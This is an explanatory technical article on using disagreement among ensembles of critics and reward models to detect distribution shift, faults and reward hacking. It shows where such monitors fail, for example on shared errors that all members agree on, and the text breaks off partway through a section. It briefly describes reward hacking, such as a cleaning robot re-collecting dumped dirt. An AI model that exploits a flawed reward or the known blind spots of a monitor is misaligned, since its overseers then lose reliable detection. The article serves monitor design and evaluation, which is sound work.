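# Disagreement between learned value estimates as an anomaly detector

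## What a disagreement detector measures

A disagreement detector runs several learned models that do the same job on one input and measures the spread of their scores. It raises an alarm when the spread is larger than it usually is on normal data. Engineers use it to look for distribution shift (a change between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives), faults in sensors and motors, and reward hacking, in which a system raises a learned reward by exploiting errors in that reward instead of doing the task better. The method is appealing partly because it can work without examples of failure and without the right answer at the time of use.

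The idea of measuring disagreement between models comes from research on choosing training data. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of models on the same examples, then asked a teacher to label inputs on which the committee split evenly. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell applied the approach to deep neural networks, using five by default, and used the spread of their predictions to judge how far to trust a prediction.

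### What the models output, and why they part company

This work uses three kinds of model. A critic comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts step by step and collects numerical rewards. Given the current state and a possible action, the critic predicts the total future reward as one number. A reward model takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a single score, based on what it learned from human or machine judgments of earlier answers. Both numbers are value estimates. A transition model instead predicts the next state, which for a robot might be a list of positions and speeds. Much of the evidence on sensor and motor faults comes from transition models. The spread works the same way for them, but the results carry over to critics only by analogy, because a critic reduces a whole future to one number and two very different futures can have the same value.

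An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that one builder trains for the same task. A panel is a group of models that different developers made separately and that judge the same item.

Committee members trained on the same data can differ when more than one answer fits that data. Seung and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. A teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and labels each input as above or below it. After a few examples, there is a gap between the largest input labeled "below" and the smallest labeled "above", and any guess inside that gap fits the data perfectly. Each committee member picks one such guess at random. The members must agree on inputs outside the gap, and they are correct there, but they can disagree on inputs inside it, where the data do not determine the label.

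However, the members do not always disagree about an input inside the gap. If the game has five members, and the hidden number, the five guesses and a new input all fall at random inside the gap, the members agree on a third of such inputs, and one in seven of those agreements is wrong. This is also the most favorable setting, because Seung and colleagues assumed that the members can learn the true rule exactly, which is not guaranteed for a critic or a reward model.

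Neural networks have the same freedom on a much larger scale. Training constrains their outputs tightly near the training examples but only loosely elsewhere, so networks that start from different random weights can give different outputs far from those examples. This is usually called epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned rather than from chance in the outcome. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) bases its detector on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of training data around an input. This relationship is approximate and holds only for a measure that a handful of networks can estimate well. With such a measure, a large spread suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike those in the training data, and a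 small spread suggests a familiar one.

### Building the alarm

The builder first has to make ensemble members that differ. The simplest way is to give each one a different random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this sufficient and trained every network on the whole dataset.

Another way is to give each member its own resample of the data. The builder draws $N$ times at random, with replacement, from the $N$ examples. The probability that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$ as $N$ grows, so each member trains on only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. That loss made results worse in the deep-ensemble experiments. Resampling is still common in control work, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor reinforcement-learning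 agents, uses it for its disagreement detector.

A builder can also vary the architecture so that the members do not all extrapolate to unseen regions in the same way. In every case, each member should be accurate and the members' errors should have little in common, but these two goals conflict. A poor member adds spread everywhere, including on normal inputs, where it only raises false alarms.

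The method that needs the least compute uses a single network with several output layers, or heads. Sedlmeier and colleagues put ten heads on two shared layers of 64 neurons, and a random mask assigned each training example to each head with probability 0.2. On average an example reached two heads, and roughly one example in nine reached none. In a variant, they added the output of a fixed, untrained random network to the heads' outputs, which widened the gap in spread between familiar and unfamiliar states. A limitation of sharing layers is that if they don't encode some feature of the input, none of the heads can detect it.

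With the members trained, the program needs a score for their spread. For critics and reward models the natural choice is the variance. If member $m$ of $M$ gives input $x$ the value $V_m(x)$, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average over members, then

$$s^2(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(V_m(x)-\bar V(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

For transition models the squared distance between predicted next states replaces the squared difference between numbers.

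When members choose between options instead of giving numbers, the program counts votes. If $n_c$ members choose option $c$, the vote split is

$$d(x)=1-\max_c \frac{n_c}{M},$$

the share of members outside the largest group. Five reward models that prefer answer A to answer B by three to two have a split of 0.4, and a unanimous five have a split of 0. With two options the maximum is one half, which is exactly the input that query by committee looks for. In that setting an even split across all the rules that fit the data means that the teacher's answer will supply one full bit of information.

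Members that output probabilities allow a finer measure, mutual information. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s probabilities over the possible answers, $\bar p$ their average, and $H$ the entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty one. Then

$$I(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the ensemble, and the second is the average uncertainty of its individual members. If two members both give heads a 50 per cent chance, the total and the average are both 1 bit, so the difference, which is the mutual information, is 0. If one member gives 99 per cent to heads and the other gives 99 per cent to tails, their average prediction is still fifty-fifty, but each member is nearly certain, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The disagreement measure in the deep-ensemble work, a sum of divergences between each member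 and the average, equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

Variance across plain value estimates does not by itself distinguish chance noise from a real shift. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) warns of this limit, though it uses the variance across independently initialised critics as a measure of model disagreement. If rewards are noisy and data are few, each critic can learn a somewhat different average even in familiar states.

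The last step is to set the threshold. The builder runs the system under normal conditions, on data that the members did not train on, records the spread at each step and picks a cut-off high in that distribution. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used the 95th percentile of scores from separate clean runs in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up in six simulated environments. That threshold should flag about 5 per cent of normal steps, and ensemble disagreement flagged 4.9 per cent. A fault-free episode of 1,000 steps would therefore have about 50 flagged steps, so anyone using such a monitor has to decide how much weight to give a single flag.

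A threshold set from normal data alone fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown, so some builders also use examples of bad states. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) used ensembles of critics for robot skills because critics gave falsely high values to unfamiliar queries. Agia set a separate variance threshold for each skill, between 0.06 and 0.12, using both normal and invalid states. Each threshold is meaningful only for its own skill, because whether a variance of 0.1 is large depends on the scale of the rewards and how much the ensemble's members ordinarily disagree.

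These formulas are limited because none of them includes the outcome. The disagreement score for a transition model compares the members' predictions with one another and never with the state that actually follows, as Mittag and colleagues point out. If a motor jams while the log still records the commanded action, the state and command both look ordinary. All members then predict the ordinary next state, so the spread stays small even though the real next state is different. A detector that measured prediction error could react at once, but the disagreement detector can react only after the jam has led the robot into an unfamiliar state.

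### Five critics and three states

Suppose a warehouse robot has five critics, each predicting the total reward the robot will collect on its current delivery. On normal runs, the variance of the five predictions is below 9 in 95 per cent of cases, so the builder sets the detector's threshold at 9. The numbers in this example are invented.

| State | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Reward the robot then collects | Alarm |
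|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry aisle, common in training | 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 | 72 | 2.0 | 72 | No |
| Fallen pallet across the aisle, never in training | 20, 41, 58, 86, 95 | 60 | 773.2 | 35 | Yes |
| Wet aisle, never in training | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 90 | 2.0 | 15 | No |

In the dry aisle, the critics' scores are close together and the estimate is good. At the fallen pallet, the critics have no relevant training data, and the variance of their scores is about 86 times the threshold. Someone who checks the robot there will find a real problem.

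The wet aisle is the dangerous one. In training, shiny floors were freshly swept, and the robot moved fastest on them. All five critics learned this cue, so they score the puddle as if it were a clean floor, and their average estimate is too high by 75. Yet the variance is 2.0, the same as in the dry aisle, so any threshold low enough to flag the wet aisle also flags the dry one. A sixth critic trained on the same data would most likely score the state near 90 as well. This is a unanimous error, in which all members agree and are wrong. The variance doesn't reveal it because the part of the error that all members share cancels out of every difference between them, and only the part specific to each member adds to the spread.

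Members of a real ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so every digit label the networks gave was wrong. The networks disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a 1.

### New, wrong, or misbehaving

The spread measures how far these particular ensemble members, after this particular training, differ on an input. People who use it as an alarm usually want to know whether the input is new, whether the estimate is wrong, or whether the system is misbehaving, and the spread measures none of these. In many situations, high spread, new inputs, wrong estimates and misbehavior occur together, so the alarm appears to work very well, but they don't always occur together.

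A value estimate can be accurate even when the input is new. If someone repaints the warehouse walls, every camera image will differ from the training images, though nothing that matters for driving has changed. An alarm on every such image would be useless to the operator. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that addresses this problem by looking for novelty in the representation that the robot's control network computes from the camera image, on the grounds that anomalies there are better signs of coming failure than anomalies in the raw image. The detector combines that signal with the network's uncertainty about what to do next.

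An estimate can be wrong even on a familiar input. If the people who judged the training answers for an ensemble of reward models tended to favour long ones, every member learns to overrate length. All of them then give a high score to a padded, mediocre answer of a common type. Because the answer resembles the training data and the members share the same bias, disagreement between them would not reveal the error.

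An agent can misbehave in a familiar state even when its critics predict the reward correctly. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up might learn to tip out its bin and collect the same dirt again. By the end of training it has done this thousands of times, and its critics agree, correctly, that a large reward is coming. The reward itself is flawed, and disagreement among critics that learned from it carries no information about that flaw. An ensemble of reward models has a better chance of detecting reward hacking, because the hack then relies on reaching situations where a learned score is wrong, and the models may disagree there, although they may also all be wrong in the same direction.

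Confusing the first two matters has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a model is unsure which label applies and whether an input comes from a different distribution are separate questions, and that improving the answer to the first will not answer the second. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. Conversely, many ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contain several objects, so classifiers trained on ImageNet are unsure about them because more than one label is right.

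Those examples concern the uncertainty of single classifiers. Ensemble disagreement can also miss unfamiliar inputs, even though mutual information removes the part of uncertainty due to ambiguity. Li and colleagues point out that if the members had unlimited normal data, they would all converge on the same function and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement therefore cannot be a measure of novelty as such, but only experiments can settle how much of it remains in an ensemble of ordinary size and training. Mittag and colleagues, who include disagreement in their benchmark, similarly treat it as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score.

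### Measuring how well the alarm works

Researchers test a detector on normal and anomalous cases whose labels they know. The most common summary of the results is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if the normal scores are 1, 2 and 4 and the anomalous scores are 3 and 9, the anomalous score is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the six-environment study, ensemble disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.864 across four kinds of fault.

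In a running system, the normal cases need to be chosen carefully because scores can drift upward during an episode for reasons unrelated to faults, making late steps look anomalous next to early ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested for this on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by labelling the later part of fault-free episodes as anomalous. Five of the eight detectors, including ensemble disagreement, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68 with no fault present. Experimenters can correct for drift by comparing each score after the onset of a fault with the score at the same time step of a fault-free twin run. Disagreement passed the equivalent check in the later six-environment study, so the drift depends on the setting, but an AUROC from control tasks means little unless the experimenters ruled out drift.

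AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator must choose one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal cases flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalies. For the same disagreement detector, it was 34.5%. The 4.9% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier comes from a threshold set on clean data, which doesn't guarantee 95% detection. Lowering the threshold to reach 95% detection raises the false-alarm rate about sevenfold. If faults affect one step in a hundred, 10,000 steps at that lower threshold would produce 95 true alarms and about 3,400 false ones.

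This measure is also much more sensitive to unanimous errors. Suppose a detector perfectly separates 90 per cent of anomalies from normal cases, but the other 10 per cent produce false agreement and have the same score distribution as normal cases. The AUROC is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, which most readers would consider very good. But to catch 95 per cent of all anomalies, the threshold must be low enough to catch half of those with false agreement, and it then also flags half of all normal cases. Papers differ in which class they hold at 95 per cent. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal inputs pass, then report the share of anomalies missed, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 0.345 above.

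Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a fault and the first alarm after it. If there is no alarm, experimenters usually enter the number of steps left in the episode. In the six-environment study, ensemble disagreement had an average delay of 27.1 steps at the threshold set on clean data, which is short relative to episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps. But an alarm that went off at random on 5 per cent of steps, each independent of the last, would have an average delay of about 20. This comparison is rough because real scores are correlated from step to step, which bunches chance alarms together and makes the waits between them longer. Still, a short delay is evidence of detection only alongside a good AUROC. A detector can also have a good AUROC but a long delay. In the LunarLander benchmark, the detector with the best average AUROC was the slowest of the eight to raise an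 alarm, because the experimenters had set its threshold at the highest score seen on clean validation data.

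## Mathematical results: what disagreement can and cannot reveal

The five critics that overrated the wet aisle are invented, but their failure follows from a general rule about errors shared by several models. A few short proofs from statistics and software engineering show how much a builder can learn from disagreement alone. These proofs apply to critics and reward models of any size.

### What a contradiction proves

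If one reward model prefers answer A, another prefers answer B, and one of the answers is better, then at least one of the models is wrong. If both prefer A, they may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry, in which any disagreement shows that two graders can't both be perfect, but even complete agreement is compatible with any level of accuracy.

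The same logic works for a whole test. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel describes an alarm for language models that grade other models' work. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on every category of answer. The program then checks whether any possible tally of right answers would allow all the graders to meet the standard. If none would, at least one grader must fall short. The alarm has no false positives if the test has right answers. But it cannot identify the grader at fault, and it does not go off when all the graders share a mistake.

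The paper's data show how many errors disagreement can miss. GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench, a benchmark for language-model judges, graded the same 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie. They disagreed on 9 pairs, so they made at least 9 errors between them. If the majority of human experts was right, the published counts imply that they made 21 errors and that both were wrong on 5 of the 16 pairs where they agreed.

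Given these votes, both graders could be above 50 per cent in all three categories if the right answers were 6 wins for the first chatbot, 14 for the second and 5 ties. The votes therefore do not prove Corrada-Emmanuel's further conclusion that at least one grader is no better than 50 per cent in some category.

### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

Value estimates are numbers, and two networks almost never give exactly the same number, so the bare fact of a difference says little. The size of the difference matters. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of input $x$. Each member's error then has two parts, its distance from the ensemble's average and the average's distance from the truth:

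$$V_m(x)-f(x)=\bigl(V_m(x)-\bar V(x)\bigr)+\bigl(\bar V(x)-f(x)\bigr).$$

Square both sides and average over the $M$ members. The cross term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero, and this leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(V_m(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2=\bigl(\bar V(x)-f(x)\bigr)^2+s^2(x).$$

The ensemble members' average squared error equals the squared error of their average estimate plus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* and named the disagreement term the ambiguity, so researchers call the identity the ambiguity decomposition.

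The squared error of the members' mean estimate cannot be negative, so the disagreement is a lower bound on their average squared error. At the fallen pallet the variance was 773.2, so the builder could tell, without knowing what reward the robot would collect, that the critics' typical error (the root of the average squared error) was at least 27.8 points. The actual figure was 37. In the wet aisle the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 1.4 points, but the typical error was 75.

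The bound applies to the members, not to their average. If two critics score a state at 20 and 50 and its true value is 35, they disagree sharply but their average is exactly right. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore wanted their networks to disagree, because among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the most disagreement has the most accurate average.

That is consistent with using disagreement as an alarm, where a large spread is a bad sign, because an alarm compares inputs within one ensemble, and the members' accuracy can change from input to input. The alarm works if the members make larger errors on the troublesome inputs and those errors point at least partly in different directions.

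In a simple experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to imitate a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between two levels. They found a strong though imperfect match between the spread of the networks' outputs and the error. An ensemble that chose its training examples through query by committee, using the spread instead of split votes to measure disagreement, also learned the function faster than one that received random examples. But they warned that a low spread does not imply a low error, and that strongly biased networks agree even on inputs outside the training set.

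### Shared and private error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the error shows up as disagreement when the ensemble members' errors are correlated. The members are reward models that score many answers to one request. On a common scale, each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero over the answers, every member's errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between pairs of members is $r$.

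The error of the ensemble's average, $\bar e$, is the sum of the $M$ errors divided by $M$. Its variance therefore contains $M$ terms equal to $\sigma^2$ and $M(M-1)$ terms that average $r\sigma^2$, all divided by $M^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,r\right).$$

The members' average squared error is $\sigma^2$. By the ambiguity decomposition, whatever the ensemble's average does not retain must appear as disagreement, so the expected disagreement is

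$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma^2-\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}\,(1-r).$$

For four members with $\sigma^2=1$, the split looks like this:

| Error correlation $r$ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the averaged error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The members' individual accuracy is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.9, they disagree a tenth as much as independent members do, but the variance of their averaged error is 3.7 times as large. A builder who picks an ensemble because its members rarely disagree may therefore be picking the least accurate one.

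If each error is a sum $e_m=c+u_m$, where $c$ is the shared error and the $u_m$ are independent private errors, then the correlation $r$ is the fraction of the error variance that is shared. The shared error has variance $r\sigma^2$ and each private error has variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. As in the wet aisle, $c$ cancels out of the disagreement, which depends only on the private errors. Averaging divides the variance of the private errors by $M$ but leaves $c$ unchanged, so disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

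If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and the same pairwise correlation on every input, the spread on an input is independent of the averaged error there. An alarm that uses the spread to catch large errors in the average would then have an AUROC of 0.5, however many members the ensemble had. Such an alarm can be useful only if $\sigma^2$ is larger on strange inputs than on ordinary ones.

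Disagreement also works as an alarm only if the correlation $r$ between the members' errors does not rise too much on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose four members have $\sigma^2=1$ and $r=0.5$ on ordinary inputs, and $\sigma^2$ rises to 9 on unfamiliar ones. If $r$ stays at 0.5, the expected disagreement rises ninefold, from 0.375 to 3.375, and the alarm works well. If $r$ rises to 0.95 because all the members rely on the same misleading cue, the expected disagreement falls slightly, to 0.34, while the variance of the averaged error rises almost fourteenfold, from 0.625 to 8.66.

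Disagreement can also be high for a harmless reason. If one reward model scores every answer to a request unusually low, the spread of scores is large for every answer, but this offset does not affect which answer ranks first. Afrin and Shihab show that such offsets add a term to the expected disagreement, and that putting the models on a common scale across the whole dataset does not necessarily remove them.

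The formula was roughly right for a pair of real reward models. Afrin and Shihab estimated $\sigma^2$ at about 0.84 and $r$ at about 0.65. The formula then predicts a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176. They measured the errors against a third, stronger reward model because they did not know the true quality of the answers.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores, including the variance, can recover the shared error. For example, if three reward models score an answer 7, 8 and 9, its true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or 3, with errors of +4, +5 and +6.

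The general proof does this for every answer at once. Each score is $q(x)+e_m(x)$, true quality plus error. For any nonzero function $h(x)$, there is a second possible world in which the true quality is $q(x)+h(x)$ and every member's error is $e_m(x)-h(x)$. The $h$ terms cancel when quality and error are added, so every member gives every answer the same score in both worlds. The variances, vote splits and correlations between scores are therefore unchanged, as is anything else a program could compute from the scores. But the shared error differs by $h(x)$. A program that reports the shared error from the scores alone must give the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

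Requiring the errors to average zero does not help, because $h$ can also average zero. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and $h$ is +2 for short answers and −2 for long ones. If the models rate both lengths without bias in the first world, they all overrate long answers by 2 points and underrate short ones by 2 in the second. Adding more models or more unlabelled answers would not distinguish the two worlds.

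The proof shows that disagreement is not guaranteed to reveal shared error, but the two could still correlate in practice. Inputs that mislead all the members in one direction may also make their estimates differ slightly, in which case the detector would flag many shared errors. Experimenters can determine whether this happens only on cases whose right answers they know, and their results apply only to inputs that behave in the same way.

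### What outside information adds

A builder needs evidence about true quality from outside the ensemble to tell the two worlds apart. Afrin and Shihab call this evidence an anchor. It could come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a separate model not used in the scoring. If the anchor were exact, subtracting it from each score would leave that score's error.

A real anchor has its own error, $\eta$, with variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting it leaves $e_m-\eta$ for every member, so $\eta$ looks like an error that all the members share. If $\eta$ is independent of the members' errors, the estimated variance of the averaged error is too high by $\tau^2$, and the disagreement does not change. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, an anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626.

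Two anchors can correct this. The builder subtracts each of them in turn from the ensemble's average score, multiplies the two results and averages the product over many answers, after removing any offset that is constant for a request:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar e-\eta_1)(\bar e-\eta_2)]=\mathbb{E}[\bar e^2]-\mathbb{E}[\bar e\,\eta_1]-\mathbb{E}[\bar e\,\eta_2]+\mathbb{E}[\eta_1\eta_2].$$

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the last three terms are zero, and the first term is the variance the builder wants. In the same simulation, this method gave 0.623.

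The method depends heavily on that independence. If both anchors share the members' bias toward long answers, the subtraction removes the shared error from the estimate, and a badly biased ensemble looks accurate. A poor anchor can also make the shared error look larger than it is.

Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended requests. The two-anchor method has worked only in simulation so far, and Afrin and Shihab consider it most credible with anchors of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a learned judge.

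A guaranteed upper bound on the variance also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers and an exact checker for maths answers as one of the anchors, their variance estimate was typically 0.017, but the bound required adding a margin of about 0.61. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to measure how far an anchor shares the judges' errors, instead of assuming that it shares none. The method assumes that a single common factor produces all the dependence. Tests can sometimes refute this assumption but never confirm it, and every real panel in the study failed the preliminary check.

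Another approach replaces the anchor with assumptions about the judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats scores as a mixture of true quality and a few hidden influences such as length or style. For continuous scores, it assumes that few judges depend on each other directly, that the hidden factors act in separate directions, and that quality causes the strongest variation common to all the judges. If length causes more of that common variation than quality does, the method will identify length as quality.

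The method reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent across 12 public benchmarks, so the assumptions seem to hold well enough for ordinary answers. They are least safe under reward hacking, where a system may be producing answers whose scores are influenced most by the shared error. When quality may not be the main influence on the scores, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers, which again serves as an anchor.

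### How many members an ensemble is worth

The variance formula also gives a simple measure of how much information correlated members carry. If $M_{\text{eff}}$ independent members had the same averaged-error variance, that variance would be $\sigma^2/M_{\text{eff}}$. Setting this equal to the formula for correlated members gives the effective number of members:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

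Four members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are equivalent to 1.08. As $M$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading language-model judges, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

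The $r$ in the formula is the correlation between the models' errors, not their scores. Two excellent reward models give highly correlated scores because both follow the true quality, even if their errors are unrelated. A builder therefore needs correct answers or a trustworthy anchor to calculate the effective number.

The effective number describes the accuracy of the average, but it does not determine how often all members are wrong together. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, and any two of them err independently, so that $r=0$ and the effective number is three. The number of wrong models could still always be odd. On each question, either exactly one model errs or all three do, with the four possible patterns equally likely. In this case, the models are wrong whenever all three agree. But the number of wrong models could instead always be even,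 in which case they are right whenever all three agree.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. On competition maths, 67 language models all failed on the same problem about 2.5 times as often as a statistical model fitted to their correlations predicted. Finding out how often a particular ensemble makes unanimous errors therefore requires counting them on labelled cases.

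### Why separately built models fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that writing programs separately does not make their failures independent. Software engineers had hoped it would in N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Expecting models to fail independently because different people built them relies on the same assumption.

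Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. This share is the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programs at random. On a given input each fails with probability $\theta(x)$ regardless of the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

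Independence predicts only the squared average, and the variance of difficulty is added to that. The variance is zero only if difficulty is the same on practically every input, so in any realistic task the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though no programmer copied another.

For example, suppose that 10 per cent of cases are hard and programs fail on half of them, while they fail on 1 per cent of the rest. The average failure rate is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.01=0.059$. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail in $0.059^2$, or about 0.35 per cent, of cases. The true rate is $0.1\times0.25+0.9\times0.0001$, or about 2.5 per cent, which is seven times as high. For five programs, the ratio is more than 4,000. The failures of any two programs have a correlation of 0.39, so no number of programs from this population is equivalent to more than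 about 2.6 independent ones.

The argument applies directly to an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds. Here $\theta(x)$ is the share of possible seeds that produce a model with the wrong answer on $x$. Given the training data, the members are independent draws, as the proof requires, but they still fail together on inputs that the data and the architecture make difficult.

However, the alarm can still work when the rate of joint failure is high. On a yes-or-no question, two random members disagree with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is highest when $\theta$ is one half. On the hard cases in the example, five members split 94 per cent of the time, so an alarm that sounds at any split would flag nearly all of them.

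The dangerous inputs are those that mislead almost all models. Five members are unanimously wrong 77 per cent of the time when $\theta$ is 0.95, and unanimously right just as often when $\theta$ is 0.05. The vote splits have the same distribution in both cases, so they cannot distinguish inputs that mislead almost all models from easy ones.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and had to assume its distribution. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They ran 27 versions of a missile-warning program, written by students at two universities, on one million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been about 126. Eight versions failed together on two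 of the inputs. Knight and Leveson caution that the result comes from one small program and may not extend to others.

Programmers can reduce joint failures by making the versions differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. If one method has trouble with 10 per cent of cases and the other with a different 10 per cent, at the same failure rates as before, joint failures fall from 2.5 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, a third of the rate expected if failures were independent. For an ensemble of value estimates, the equivalent would be to vary the training data or the kind of model, since changing the seed does not change the pattern of difficulty.

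## Theory and measurement: how training and model size change disagreement

The proofs so far took the members' private errors as given, but in practice the training procedure determines how large those errors are. Training for longer or using a bigger network can change the disagreement even when the data leave the same amount of uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, takes this concern furthest, with two theorems about idealised training. In one, the disagreement vanishes while the uncertainty remains. In the other, the size of the disagreement depends on how the builder chose the starting weights.

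### When every member reaches the same prediction

Young's first example has a hidden coin and two regions of input. All the training inputs come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. The model then has to predict a label in region 1, where the label matches the hidden coin nine times in ten.

Data from region 0 do not help with that, and neither would a million more labels from it. The two labels remain equally likely, which amounts to 0.693 nats of uncertainty (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Someone who knew how the hidden coin had landed would still be wrong one time in ten, which accounts for 0.325 nats. The other 0.368 nats are epistemic, because they come from not knowing how the coin landed. Ten labels from region 1 would bring this epistemic part below 0.01 nats.

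An ensemble could in principle report the correct mutual information of 0.368 nats if half its members gave label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half gave it 0.1, but good training rules this out. The theorem covers networks trained on many versions of a problem, here with a fresh toss of the hidden coin each time, so that they can predict from a new dataset without retraining. Training minimises log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and in region 1 the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is one half. Every well-trained member therefore outputs one half, and the disagreement is zero.

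The general result is the collapse theorem, which applies when the network family includes the best possible predictor, that predictor is unique, and longer training brings a network from almost any random seed arbitrarily close to it. Under these conditions, the variance, the mutual information and similar measures of spread all shrink to zero as training continues, however many members the ensemble has.

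Young tested this on the coin problem with ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensemble's estimate was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after training 3,000 times as long. The early estimate was closer only by accident, since barely trained networks disagree mainly because their random starting weights differ.

The fully trained members each give both labels a probability of one half, so they are not overconfident, and an alarm based on the total uncertainty of the prediction would still go off. Critics and reward models usually lack that safeguard because they output a single number. If the hidden coin decided whether a robot collected 0 or 100, critics that minimised squared error over many tosses would all predict 50, and neither that score nor the spread between critics would show that 50 never happens.

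The example is extreme because region 1 never appears in the training data. If a small fraction of the data came from there, the uncertainty would eventually disappear as the dataset grew, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. A situation that occurs once in a million examples will probably not appear in a dataset of ten thousand.

### Starting noise that survives training

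Most ensembles train on one fixed dataset, and many different networks fit it equally well. The collapse theorem does not apply in this case because no single predictor is best. Young's second theorem covers a simple version, a linear model with more weights than training examples.

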